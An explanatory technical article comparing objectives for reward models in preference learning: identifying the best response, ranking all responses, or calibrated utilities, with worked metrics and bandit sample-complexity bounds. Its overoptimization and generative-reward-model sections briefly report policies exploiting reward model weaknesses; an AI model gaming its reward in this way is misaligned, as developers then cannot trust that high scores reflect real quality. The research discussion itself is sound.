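# Should preference learning identify the best response or rank all responses well?

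## How preference data becomes a reward model and then a policy

Preference learning trains a language model from judgements, made by people or other AI models, about which responses to a prompt are better. A second model, the reward model, learns from these judgements to give any response a numerical score. Developers use the scores to select good responses or to train the language model to produce them more often. The best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), gained wide attention through the release of ChatGPT. It suits qualities that people recognise easily but struggle to write down as a rule, such as a helpful tone or a clear explanation.

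A reward model's training does not quite match its later use. The usual training loss averages over labelled pairs without accounting for how good the responses are, so a comparison between two poor responses counts as much as one between two excellent ones. But the finished model is mostly used to favour the responses it scores highest. If it orders the poor responses perfectly but confuses the best with the merely good, it will be right about most pairs and still steer the language model towards the wrong answers. This mismatch raises the question of whether preference learning should aim to identify the best response or to rank all responses well.

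### From comparisons to scores

The process starts with a language model that already follows instructions. Researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt. The policy generates two or more responses to a prompt, and a labeller marks the best one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) notes that such judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

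InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model, set the pattern for later work. According to Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, OpenAI used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and studied rankings of four to nine responses per prompt, which it then split into pairs. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, of which eight include the top response and 28 compare the remaining responses with each other. OpenAI reweighted the data so that a prompt with nine responses would not outweigh a prompt with four, but the pairs within each prompt still had equal weight.

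Labellers sometimes also record how much better the preferred response is. Lambert reports that developers commonly discard this and keep only which response was preferred. Meta included the size of the preference in the loss for its Llama 2 models, then dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements at larger scale.

To turn comparisons into scores, one needs an assumption about how scores produce choices. The standard assumption is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each response a reward $r$ and makes the chance of preferring response A to response B a logistic function of the difference:

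$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A's reward exceeds B's by 1, labellers prefer A 73% of the time. Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference matters, so rewards of 4 and 3 predict the same 73% as rewards of −6 and −7. Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt changes none of the predicted choices, even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt. Comparisons within prompts therefore cannot show whether a score of 2 on one prompt means the same as a score of 2 on another.

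The reward model itself is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for a prompt and response. Training adjusts it to make the observed choices as probable as possible. For a prompt $x$ with chosen response $y_c$ and rejected response $y_r$, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the labeller's choice:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

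Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula. The loss is 0.31 when the model scores the chosen response 1 higher than the rejected one, 0.69 when the scores are tied, and 1.31 when the chosen response scores 1 lower. If many labellers judge the same pair and 73% choose A, the average loss is lowest when A scores 1 higher than the other response. Minimizing the loss therefore teaches the model the size of the gap as well as the order.

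Training concentrates on the pairs that the model gets wrong. The slope of the loss is 0.73 when the model scores the rejected response higher by 1, and 0.27 when it scores the preferred response higher by 1. But the slope depends only on the gap between the two scores, not on where the responses fall in the list. Swapping the eighth and ninth responses adds as much to the loss as swapping the first and second if the gaps are equal.

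### Three uses of the scores

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. The policy's weights do not change. Developers can also fine-tune a model on the selected responses, which is called rejection sampling. To build chat data for a 2026 model, NVIDIA sampled several responses per prompt from another company's model, GLM-5, and used a reward model to select the best one for each turn of the conversation (*Nemotron 3 Ultra*, 2026).

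Reinforcement learning instead changes the policy. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Left alone, this could push the policy anywhere the scores are high, so the standard objective subtracts a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

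The first term is the average score of the responses that the policy $\pi$ produces. The second is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the logarithm of the ratio of each response's new probability to its old one, and it is zero when the two policies agree. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. According to Rafailov and colleagues, this penalty keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

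Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reinforcement learning stage. The objective above has an exact solution, in which each response's old probability is multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. Rafailov and colleagues solved this relation for the reward. Up to a constant for each prompt, the reward equals $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. The constant cancels when one subtracts the reward of one response from that of another, so the Bradley-Terry loss becomes a loss on the policy itself:

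$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

Training widens the gap between the chosen and the rejected response, relative to the starting policy. Lambert notes that in practice the probability of both often falls, with the rejected response's falling further.

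DPO needs pairs of chosen and rejected responses, which a reward model or another AI judge can label. The judge scores several responses to a prompt, and the developer takes a higher-scoring one as chosen and a lower-scoring one as rejected. According to Lambert, most of the popular datasets for DPO and its relatives now come from AI ratings. The plain DPO loss depends only on which response won, not on how far apart the two scores were, which is why several variants of DPO add a margin or an offset.

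### Overoptimization and the gold reward model

People care about the true reward of a response, but a reward model gives only an imperfect estimate of it, called the proxy reward. Overoptimization occurs when further increases in the proxy reward lower the true reward. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The reward model's estimates become harder to trust as reinforcement learning proceeds. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) explains that the policy moves towards responses unlike those in the comparison data, so the reward model has to extrapolate. Finding where the true reward starts to fall would require asking people about the policy's responses repeatedly during optimization. This is very expensive because the differences are often small and take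 many labels to detect.

For this reason, researchers often use a second reward model in place of people. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) developed this design at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project, called it the "gold" reward model, and treated its scores as the truth. The policy generated pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the gold model labelled the higher-scoring one as preferred. The researchers used 100,000 of these comparisons, with a tenth held back for testing, to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against the proxies, by best-of-n sampling and by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

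This setup lets researchers easily compute the true reward of any response. Using human judges would have made it hard to establish, for instance, that the KL penalty did not measurably improve gold reward at a given distance from the starting policy. In these experiments the penalty acted much like stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues caution that the result may depend heavily on the training settings.

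Unlike human labels, the gold model's labels in this simulation had no noise, which matters for the choice between objectives. The response with the higher gold score always won, however small its lead. Human labellers disagree, and under the Bradley-Terry model a response with a lead of 1 would still lose 27% of the time. A single noiseless label is enough to order two nearly equal responses, but noiseless labels don't measure the size of the gap, so Gao and colleagues had to rescale the proxies' scores afterwards. The gold model is also a learned model with its own flaws. Results from it apply to people only to the extent that proxies misjudge human preferences in roughly the way they misjudge the gold model's.

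### Reward models beside verifiers and rubrics

As of 2026, learned preference scores are one of several sources of reward. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the outcome by comparing an answer with a known solution or by running tests. Developers call training on these checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For open-ended tasks, many developers now write rubrics, which *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes as lists of explicit criteria. A language model judges each criterion, and the judgements are combined into one number. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes training on verifiable or rubric-graded tasks as "now a standard stage of post-training".

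According to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), preference-based reward models apply to almost any task but need preference data and can be opaque, while verifiable rewards are reliable but require an outcome that a machine can check. Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models removed the KL penalty, partly because their rewards were less prone to overoptimization.

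Companies differ in how they train models on tasks that no program can check. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek replaced conventional scalar reward models for these tasks with rubric-guided data and a generative reward model, a language model that reasons in text before it gives a verdict. The policy being trained also acts as this judge. NVIDIA kept a separate RLHF stage for *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), after the training on verifiable rewards, to improve instruction-following, robustness and the general quality of interaction.

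NVIDIA's reward models are also generative, but they still learn from preference data and compare responses. The one in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) analyzes the strengths and weaknesses of two responses, scores each for helpfulness, and ranks them. The team ran it on every pair of responses sampled for a prompt and aggregated the results into rewards. The optimizer therefore still receives a number for each response, and it still matters which of those numbers are accurate.

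The evidence that generative reward models are better is mixed. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites several studies in which generative reward models generalized better than Bradley-Terry models, so the NVIDIA team expected policies to exploit them less. Lambert writes that they tend to trail existing reward models on reward model benchmarks. Both can be true, since a benchmark score on fixed responses need not predict how well a reward model works once a policy optimizes against it. While later building *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, NVIDIA researchers saw larger and more capable policies exploit the reward model's weaknesses more often. Generative reward models with reasoning reduced this but left substantial failures, so the team trained a bigger reward model on more data.

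## Three objectives: the best response, the full ranking, calibrated utilities

A reward model can be accurate in three ways. It can give the best response the highest score, put all the responses in the correct order, or assign scores whose gaps match the gaps in quality. A small example shows how much these can differ.

Suppose a policy has five possible responses to a prompt, A to E, with true rewards of 1.0, 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0. Three reward models score them. Model 1 puts A first but reverses the other four, giving A, E, D, C, B. Model 2 only swaps the top two, giving B, A, C, D, E. Model 3 orders A to D correctly but puts E, the worst response, first, giving E, A, B, C, D.

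### Finding the best response

Top-choice accuracy is the share of prompts on which the reward model gives its highest score to the best response in a list. Model 1 succeeds on this prompt and the other two fail. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) measures top-choice accuracy on lists of four responses with one correct answer, so random guessing gives 25% accuracy. Top-choice accuracy and pairwise accuracy are the same on a list of two responses, so the choice between them only arises with three or more.

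Top-choice accuracy counts every miss equally. Models 2 and 3 both get zero here, although Model 2 chose a response worth 0.9 and Model 3 chose one worth nothing. Simple regret separates them. It is the true reward of the best available response minus that of the response chosen:

$$\text{regret} = \max_y r(y) - r(\hat{y}), \qquad \hat{y} = \arg\max_y \hat{r}(y)$$

Here $r$ is the true reward and $\hat{r}$ is the model's score. The regret is 0 for Model 1, 0.1 for Model 2 and 1.0 for Model 3.

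*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou et al., 2024) uses a rescaled version for lists of five responses. The score is the chosen response's value minus the average, divided by the best response's value minus the average. A perfect choice scores 1, and a random choice scores 0 on average. The average response in the example is worth 0.52, so Model 2 scores 0.38/0.48, or 0.79, and Model 3 scores −1.08. The rescaling helps when some prompts have a much wider range of rewards than others.

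A looser goal is to find any response within a set tolerance of the best. With a tolerance of 0.1, B is good enough and Model 2 passes. This can greatly reduce labelling, because labellers don't have to determine which of two nearly equal responses is better. But both regret and tolerance require numerical true rewards, which a gold reward model can supply but human comparisons alone can't.

### Ranking all the responses

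Pairwise accuracy is the share of response pairs that the reward model puts in the right order. Five responses make ten pairs. Model 1 correctly orders only the four pairs that include A, so its accuracy is 40%. Model 2 misorders one pair and gets 90%, and Model 3 misorders the four pairs that include E and gets 60%.

Kendall's tau is the number of correctly ordered pairs minus the number of wrongly ordered ones, divided by the number of pairs. Without ties, it is pairwise accuracy rescaled to run from −1 to 1. Spearman's correlation compares positions instead, and a response far from its proper place lowers it much more than one that is off by a single place. Spearman's correlation is zero for both Model 1 and Model 3, even though one selects the best response and the other the worst.

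Normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) comes from research on search engines and gives the top of the list more weight. Each response adds its gain, a measure of its value, divided by a number that grows with its position:

$$\mathrm{DCG} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{g_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

Here $g_i$ is the gain of the response that the model puts in position $i$. The first position has a weight of 1, the second 0.63 and the fifth 0.39. Dividing by the total for the perfect order gives a score of at most 1 when the gains are not negative. With true rewards as gains, Model 1 gets 0.87 and Model 3 gets 0.72, which reverses their order on pairwise accuracy. Wen and colleagues use each response's true rank as its gain, so they don't need numerical rewards.

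| | Perfect scores | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | A, B, C, D, E | A, E, D, C, B | B, A, C, D, E | E, A, B, C, D |
| Finds the best response | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Simple regret | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 100% | 40% | 90% | 60% |
| Kendall's tau | 1 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Spearman's correlation | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| NDCG | 1 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.72 |
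| True reward, best of all five | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| True reward, best of two | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

The last row is the average result when the policy draws two different responses at random and the reward model picks one. Model 1 now does worse than picking a response at random, which averages 0.52, because six of the ten pairs don't contain A and it gets all six wrong. Model 2's one mistake lowers the result by 0.1 in one pair out of ten, so its average is only 0.01 below the best possible. Identifying the best response in a long list helps little if the policy rarely produces that response.

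### Measuring how much better a response is

A calibrated utility is a score whose differences measure how much better one response is than another, on one scale for all prompts. The direct test is the squared error on reward differences, averaged over pairs:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big((\hat{r}(y) - \hat{r}(y')) - (r(y) - r(y'))\big)^2\Big]$$

Suppose a fourth model gives the five responses evenly spaced scores of 1.0, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. The order is perfect, but the model more than doubles A's lead over B and shrinks B's lead over C from 0.4 to 0.25. Its mean squared error is 0.0115. A test for a common scale also has to include pairs of responses to different prompts, because only those pairs are affected if a model adds 10 to every score on one prompt.

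Researchers often use correlations instead, because a learned score may have the right proportions in the wrong units. Pearson's correlation measures how close the scores are to a linear function of the true rewards. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023), a study of machine translation metrics, shows that Pearson's correlation favours noisy linear scores over perfectly ordered nonlinear ones, while Kendall's tau does the reverse. Outliers can also inflate Pearson's correlation. In one of the paper's examples, adding a single extreme point raised it to 0.99, while Kendall's tau was 0.82.

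*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) introduces a more specialised measure, the Pearson distance correlation, which compares the sizes of the predicted gaps with the sizes of the true gaps and ignores their direction. A model that gave the example responses scores of −1.0, −0.9, −0.5, −0.2 and 0 would get a perfect 1, despite putting every pair in the wrong order. The correlation is meant to be used alongside measures of order.

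Usually, though, calibration refers to the accuracy of the predicted preference probabilities. If a reward model is calibrated in this sense, the first response wins in 70% of the pairs where the model gives it a 70% chance of winning. *RewardUQ* (2026) gives the standard measure, expected calibration error, which groups the predictions into bins and averages the difference between predicted and observed frequency in each bin, weighting larger bins more heavily. The same idea extends to longer lists, and *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) tests how well reward models are calibrated when naming the best of four responses.

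Calibrated probabilities do not guarantee useful scores. A model that gives every response the same score predicts 50% for every pair. If the pairs come in random order, the first response wins half the time, so the calibration error is zero even though the scores contain no information. Calibrated probabilities within prompts also do not guarantee a common scale across prompts, because adding a constant to every score for one prompt leaves its probabilities unchanged.

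Conversely, useful utilities can produce badly calibrated probabilities. Suppose labellers follow the Bradley-Terry model with the true rewards, so that they prefer A to E 73% of the time. Doubling all the scores changes only their unit, but it raises the predicted probability to 88%. In synthetic data, Kaufmann and colleagues found that calibration error changed both when they rescaled the utilities and when they flipped the order of some pairs, so it could not isolate how well a model had learned the sizes of the gaps between utilities.

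### Which objective implies which

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) provides a general way to compare such objectives. One kind of information determines another if any two reward functions that agree on the first also agree on the second. Two reward functions with the same differences in reward between responses rank the responses in the same order, and two with the same order have the same best response. Exact utilities therefore determine the ranking, and an exact ranking determines the best response.

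Neither step works in reverse. If we know only that A is best, the other four responses could be in any of 24 orders. Even the full order doesn't tell us how far apart the utilities are, since any five decreasing numbers would fit it.

In practice reward models are only approximately right, and then even the forward implications can fail. Suppose a model gives the true rewards except that A gets 0.94 and B gets 0.96. Its mean squared error on differences is 0.0036, less than a third of the error for the evenly spaced scores. Yet it ranks the responses in the same order as Model 2 and so misses the best one, while the evenly spaced scores rank them all correctly. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) proves that a smaller squared error lowers an upper bound on the average pairwise error, but a model with a low average error can still get the top pair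 wrong.

A model that ranks responses well overall can do much worse at picking the best one. If a model orders 100 responses perfectly except that it puts the worst one first, it misorders only 99 of the 4,950 pairs. Its pairwise accuracy is 98% and its Spearman correlation is 0.94, but it selects the worst response whenever it chooses from the full list.

Limiting the largest error in the scores also limits how much worse the chosen response can be than the best one. If every score is within 0.05 of the true reward, the chosen response can be at most 0.1 worse, because its score can be at most 0.05 too high and the best response's score at most 0.05 too low. Adding the same constant to every score does not change this limit. But standard training and evaluation control the average error, which can be low even when one response has a large error and is then selected.

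### What the Bradley-Terry loss identifies

Minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss trains a model to match the sizes of the gaps between scores. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that this is equivalent to minimizing the average KL divergence between the true and predicted preference probabilities, weighted by how often each pair occurs. If some set of scores can reproduce all the true probabilities, the loss is lowest when the model matches those probabilities on the pairs in the data. Each pair's probability $p$ then determines the gap between its two scores, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.

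With enough data, and if its assumption holds, the loss therefore gives the utilities within each prompt up to a constant, which is enough to determine the ranking and the best response. The constant doesn't change the optimal policy under the usual training objective, which includes a KL penalty. Rafailov and colleagues prove this for any two reward functions that differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt.

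Large gaps are hard to estimate even when the assumption holds. Moving a preference probability from 50% to 51% adds 0.04 to the gap, while moving it from 98% to 99% adds 0.70. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) prove that, under some smoothness conditions, neural reward models converge to the true reward up to a constant. Their bound on the error in the gap gets worse as the probability approaches 0 or 1, so they recommend comparing responses with fairly similar rewards.

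Noiseless labels, like those from a gold reward model, give only the order of the responses. If A always beats B, the loss keeps falling as the model widens the gap between their scores, so the final gap depends on when training stops and on any penalty for large scores. Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons with Bradley-Terry noise contain more information about the reward.

The assumption can also be false. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices. According to Pukdee and colleagues, minimizing the loss then gives the closest fit the Bradley-Terry model allows. Pairs that are compared more often have more weight in this fit, so changing which pairs people compare can change the scores even if nobody's preferences change.

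Disagreement between labellers creates a subtler problem. Suppose six out of ten labellers value B more than A by 0.1, while the other four value A more than B by 0.9. On average, A is better by 0.3. But if all ten choose the response they value more, B wins 60% of the comparisons and gets the higher score. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) cites the general result, due to Siththaranjan and colleagues. When preferences depend on something the reward model cannot observe, and the pairs are a uniform random sample, the loss orders responses by their average chance of winning rather than their expected utility.

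Even a perfect fit to the choices does not prove that the scores measure quality. Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley-Terry model fits exactly if the winning and losing responses are drawn independently from a "good" and a "bad" generator. A response's score is then the logarithm of its probability under the good generator divided by its probability under the bad one. A harmless verbal habit of the good generator would raise the score just as a real improvement would.

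Careless labelling causes a similar ambiguity. If labellers prefer A to B 73% of the time, A's utility may be higher by 1. It may also be higher by 2 if labellers pay half as much attention, or no higher at all if they lean towards A by default. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparison probabilities alone cannot distinguish these explanations, so more data of the same kind or a larger reward model would not help.

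### The argument that order is enough

Given these difficulties, one might give up on the gaps. Sun and colleagues argue that reward modelling never needed them. The purpose of a reward model is to find good responses, and any strictly increasing transformation of the true reward has its maximum in the same place. They therefore propose order consistency as the objective:

$$\big(\hat{r}(x_1,y_1) - \hat{r}(x_2,y_2)\big)\big(r(x_1,y_1) - r(x_2,y_2)\big) > 0$$

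This must hold for any two prompt-response pairs with different true rewards. Training with the Bradley-Terry loss also aims for accurate probabilities, which Sun and colleagues call "a potentially harder problem". They compare this with image and other neural classifiers, which people use for their accuracy even though their confidence scores are often too high.

Their alternative is an ordinary classifier that predicts whether a response won or lost its comparison, without seeing the competing response. The classifier's log-odds serve as the reward. They compared it with Bradley-Terry models in more than 12,000 runs, covering six language models and two datasets, and found it a workable substitute.

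The argument is correct for choosing from a list when the scores put the list in exactly the right order. Sun and colleagues also prove that an imperfect model orders responses nearly correctly if it agrees closely enough with the labels. But the theorem requires agreement with more than 85% of the labels. In their worked cases, labellers correctly order only 67% to 84% of the pairs from a single prompt, and no model can agree with fresh labels more often than the labellers are right. A model could still learn the correct order from such labels, but this theorem doesn't guarantee it.

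Reinforcement learning compares averages, and order is also not enough for that. Taking the square roots of the true rewards in the example gives scores of 1.0, 0.95, 0.71, 0.45 and 0, which keep the same order. A policy that always gives C has a true average reward of 0.50 and an average score of 0.71. A policy that gives B half the time and D half the time has a true average reward of 0.55 but an average score of 0.70, so the worse policy gets the higher average score. A policy that could always answer A would avoid the problem, but the KL penalty generally keeps some probability on other responses. Skalse and colleagues reach the related conclusion that, in environments with random outcomes, knowing only the order is not enough to find the optimal policy.

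The gaps between scores also affect how fast a policy learns. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that accuracy doesn't measure these gaps and prove that training can be very slow when the policy's likely responses all get nearly the same score.

### Ties

Some responses are equally good, and the measures treat these ties differently. If the example had a sixth response exactly as good as A, simple regret would need no change, because it would be zero for either response. Top-choice accuracy would have to accept both. Pairwise accuracy, as Razin and colleagues define it, counts a tied pair as correct only if the two scores are exactly equal. A model that gives finely graded scores will almost never give two responses the same score, so even an excellent one will usually get at most 14 of the 15 pairs right.

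How ties are handled matters a great deal in some data. Deutsch and colleagues found that expert ratings were tied for 53% of the pairs in one English-to-German test, mostly because neither translation had any errors. Several versions of Kendall's tau drop such pairs. In one of the paper's examples, six translations have true scores of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. A metric that scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 gives the four equal translations different scores, yet gets a perfect 1.0 on three versions of tau. Deutsch and colleagues' version of pairwise accuracy counts correctly predicted ties, so this metric gets 60%, while one that ties the four equal translations and only swaps the last two gets 93%. To avoid penalising metrics that rarely produce ties, they add a procedure that converts some of the metric's score differences into ties.

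Ties in the reward model's own scores need a rule too, especially when a language model judge gives whole-number ratings. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) counts the judge as correct only if it rates the best response above all the others. A judge that gives the top rating to both the best response and one other response therefore gets no credit, although breaking the tie at random would pick the best response half the time.

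RewardBench 2 has a separate set of questions with many correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Malik and colleagues check whether every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one. They also check whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct answers. A reward model that scores "red" far above "green" could pass the first check and fail the second. In reinforcement learning, that model would push the policy towards always answering "red".

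## How many comparisons each objective needs

The three objectives also differ in how many comparisons they need. Finding the best response can take thousands of times fewer comparisons than ranking the whole list, or almost as many, depending on which responses are close in quality. In *Best-arm Identification Algorithms for Multi-Armed Bandits in the Fixed Confidence Setting*, Jamieson and Nowak date the problem of finding the best of several options from few trials to the 1950s.

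### Finding the best option

Best-arm identification involves a fixed list of options, each with an unknown average reward. Each trial of an option gives a noisy measurement of its average reward, and the aim is to find the option with the highest average in as few trials as possible. Researchers call the options arms, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits.

In most bandit problems the rewards collected along the way count, so trying a bad option lowers the total. In best-arm identification, only the final choice counts. *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Audibert, Bubeck and Munos) gives the example of cosmetics, which are tested before they go on sale. Preference labelling is similar. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) points out that asking a labeller to rate two bad responses harms nobody.

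*Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (Garivier and Kaufmann, 2016) defines two versions of the problem. In the fixed-confidence version, one sets an acceptable chance of error, such as 5%, and tries to reach it in as few trials as possible. In the fixed-budget version, one sets the number of trials and tries to make the chance of error as small as possible.

The number of trials needed depends mainly on the gaps between the options' rewards. The average of $m$ trials has a typical error proportional to $1/\sqrt{m}$. Telling apart two options whose rewards differ by $\Delta$ requires an error smaller than $\Delta$. The number of trials needed is therefore proportional to $1/\Delta^2$, so halving the gap quadruples it.

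The same rule applies to comparisons. Suppose labellers prefer the better of two items with probability $1/2 + h$. *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (Heckel, Shah and colleagues, 2016) uses a standard inequality to show that the chance of the worse item winning a majority is below $\delta$ after $\log(1/\delta)/(2h^2)$ comparisons. For a 5% chance of error, this formula gives 29 comparisons if labellers prefer the better item 73% of the time, about 600 if they prefer it 55% of the time, and about 15,000 at 51%.

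With more than two options, the cost is roughly a sum:

$$H_{\text{best}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{\Delta_i^2}$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the gap between option $i$ and the best option or, for the best option itself, its lead over the runner-up. Audibert and colleagues prove that the number of trials needed is of this order, up to a logarithmic factor. Options far below the best add little to the sum because a few trials can rule them out.

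Their Successive Rejects algorithm uses this under a fixed budget by dropping the option with the lowest average at the end of each phase. With five options and 1,000 trials, it drops one option after each has had 112 trials, another after 140 and a third after 186. The last two get 279 trials each. Carpentier and Locatelli (2016) prove in *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem* that the extra logarithmic factor is unavoidable when the budget is fixed. Degenne (2023) shows in *On the Existence of a Complexity in Fixed Budget Bandit Identification* that no single fixed-budget algorithm achieves the best possible error rate on every problem, even with two options and yes-or-no outcomes.

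### Ranking every option

A full ranking has to separate each option from its neighbours in the order, however poor they all are. Ren, Liu and Shroff (2019), in *On Sample Complexity Upper and Lower Bounds for Exact Ranking*, prove that the cost is again a sum of inverse squared gaps, but each gap now runs to the nearest neighbour:

$$H_{\text{rank}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{\tilde{\Delta}_i^2}, \qquad \tilde{\Delta}_i = \min_{j \neq i} |r_i - r_j|$$

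The gaps in this result are differences in the chance of winning a comparison, not in reward. The result also holds under the Bradley-Terry model. The full bound includes a factor of about $\log(n/\delta)$ because all $n$ positions have to be right at once. Letting labellers pick the best of several items, instead of the better of two, does not improve the bound in the worst case.

Two lists of five responses show how much the gaps matter. The first has a clear winner and four nearly equal losers. The second is the earlier example of responses A to E, in which the top two are close. The table leaves out the factors for noise and confidence. Its last column applies the $1/\sqrt{m}$ rule to the third objective, calibrated utilities.

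| True rewards | Finding the best | Ranking all five | Measuring each reward to within 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear winner: 1.0, 0.5, 0.49, 0.48, 0.47 | 19 | 40,004 | 2,000 |
| A to E: 1.0, 0.9, 0.5, 0.2, 0 | 207 | 261 | 2,000 |

For the list with a clear winner, ranking all the responses takes about 2,000 times as many comparisons as finding the best one. Almost all of those comparisons go to putting 0.5, 0.49, 0.48 and 0.47 in order, which makes no difference to anyone who will use only the top response. For A to E, ranking takes only a quarter more comparisons, because telling A from B is the hardest part of both tasks and ordering the rest adds relatively few.

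The number of trials needed to measure the rewards does not depend on the gaps. Measuring one reward to within 0.05 takes about $1/0.05^2$, or 400, trials, whether the response is excellent or terrible. A few trials can be enough to rule out E as the best response, but not to measure how bad it is.

To turn the table into trial counts, suppose each reading has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the chance of error must be at most 5%. Garivier and Kaufmann's lower bound then implies that any method needs on average at least 101 trials to find the clear winner, and at least 1,095 to find A. They also give an algorithm whose average number of trials approaches the minimum possible as the allowed chance of error shrinks.

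Labellers usually compare responses instead of rating them, so the relevant gaps are in win rates. Heckel and colleagues score each item by its chance of beating a random opponent from the list. If labellers follow the Bradley-Terry model, the figures for the list with a clear winner rise to about 200 for finding the best response and 420,000 for ranking all five. Both figures grow, by nearly the same factor, because a lead of 0.01 in reward raises the chance of winning from 50% to only 50.25%.

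### Close calls at the top

Finding the best of A to E takes 207 units, 200 of which go to telling A and B apart. Yet choosing B by mistake loses only 0.1 in reward. Finding the top two without deciding between them takes fewer comparisons, and Heckel and colleagues' theorem also covers this goal. The gaps for A and B are then measured to C, the best response outside the pair, and the gaps for C, D and E are measured to B. This reduces the total from 207 units to about 20. Tossing a coin between A and B would then give an expected regret of 0.05.

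Simple regret is often a better target than identifying the exact best response. The probability of error, like top-choice accuracy, counts every miss equally, so it requires the most labelling when the best responses are nearly equal and a mistake matters least. Simple regret avoids this problem because it measures how much worse the chosen response is than the best one, so missing a gap too small to detect adds little regret.

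Audibert and colleagues show that, with rewards between 0 and 1, expected simple regret is at most the probability of error and at least that probability times the gap between the best two responses. Both shrink exponentially as the budget grows, so the paper analyses only the probability of error. This is reasonable if the budget is large relative to the gaps. But if the best two responses differ by 0.001, regret can be a thousand times smaller than the probability of error. Scheid and colleagues choose simple regret because the gap between two responses from a language model can be arbitrarily close to zero.

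In the extreme case, two responses are exactly tied for best, and $H_{\text{best}}$ is infinite because no number of trials can show that one is better. The obvious remedy is to accept either one. *Optimal Best-Arm Identification under Fixed Confidence with Multiple Optima* (2025) gives an optimal algorithm for this, but the algorithm has to know in advance how many options are tied for best, which a developer would rarely know about a set of responses.

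Rankings should be allowed the same tolerance, which removes much of their disadvantage. In *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons*, Falahatgar, Pichapati and colleagues (2017) use a knockout tournament to find an item that loses to the best one with probability at most $\frac{1}{2} + \epsilon$. This takes on the order of $\frac{n}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{1}{\delta}$ comparisons, where $\delta$ is the allowed chance of error. If $\delta = 1/n$, a ranking in which every misplaced pair is within the same tolerance takes about $\frac{n \log n}{\epsilon^2}$ comparisons, apart from a very slowly growing factor.

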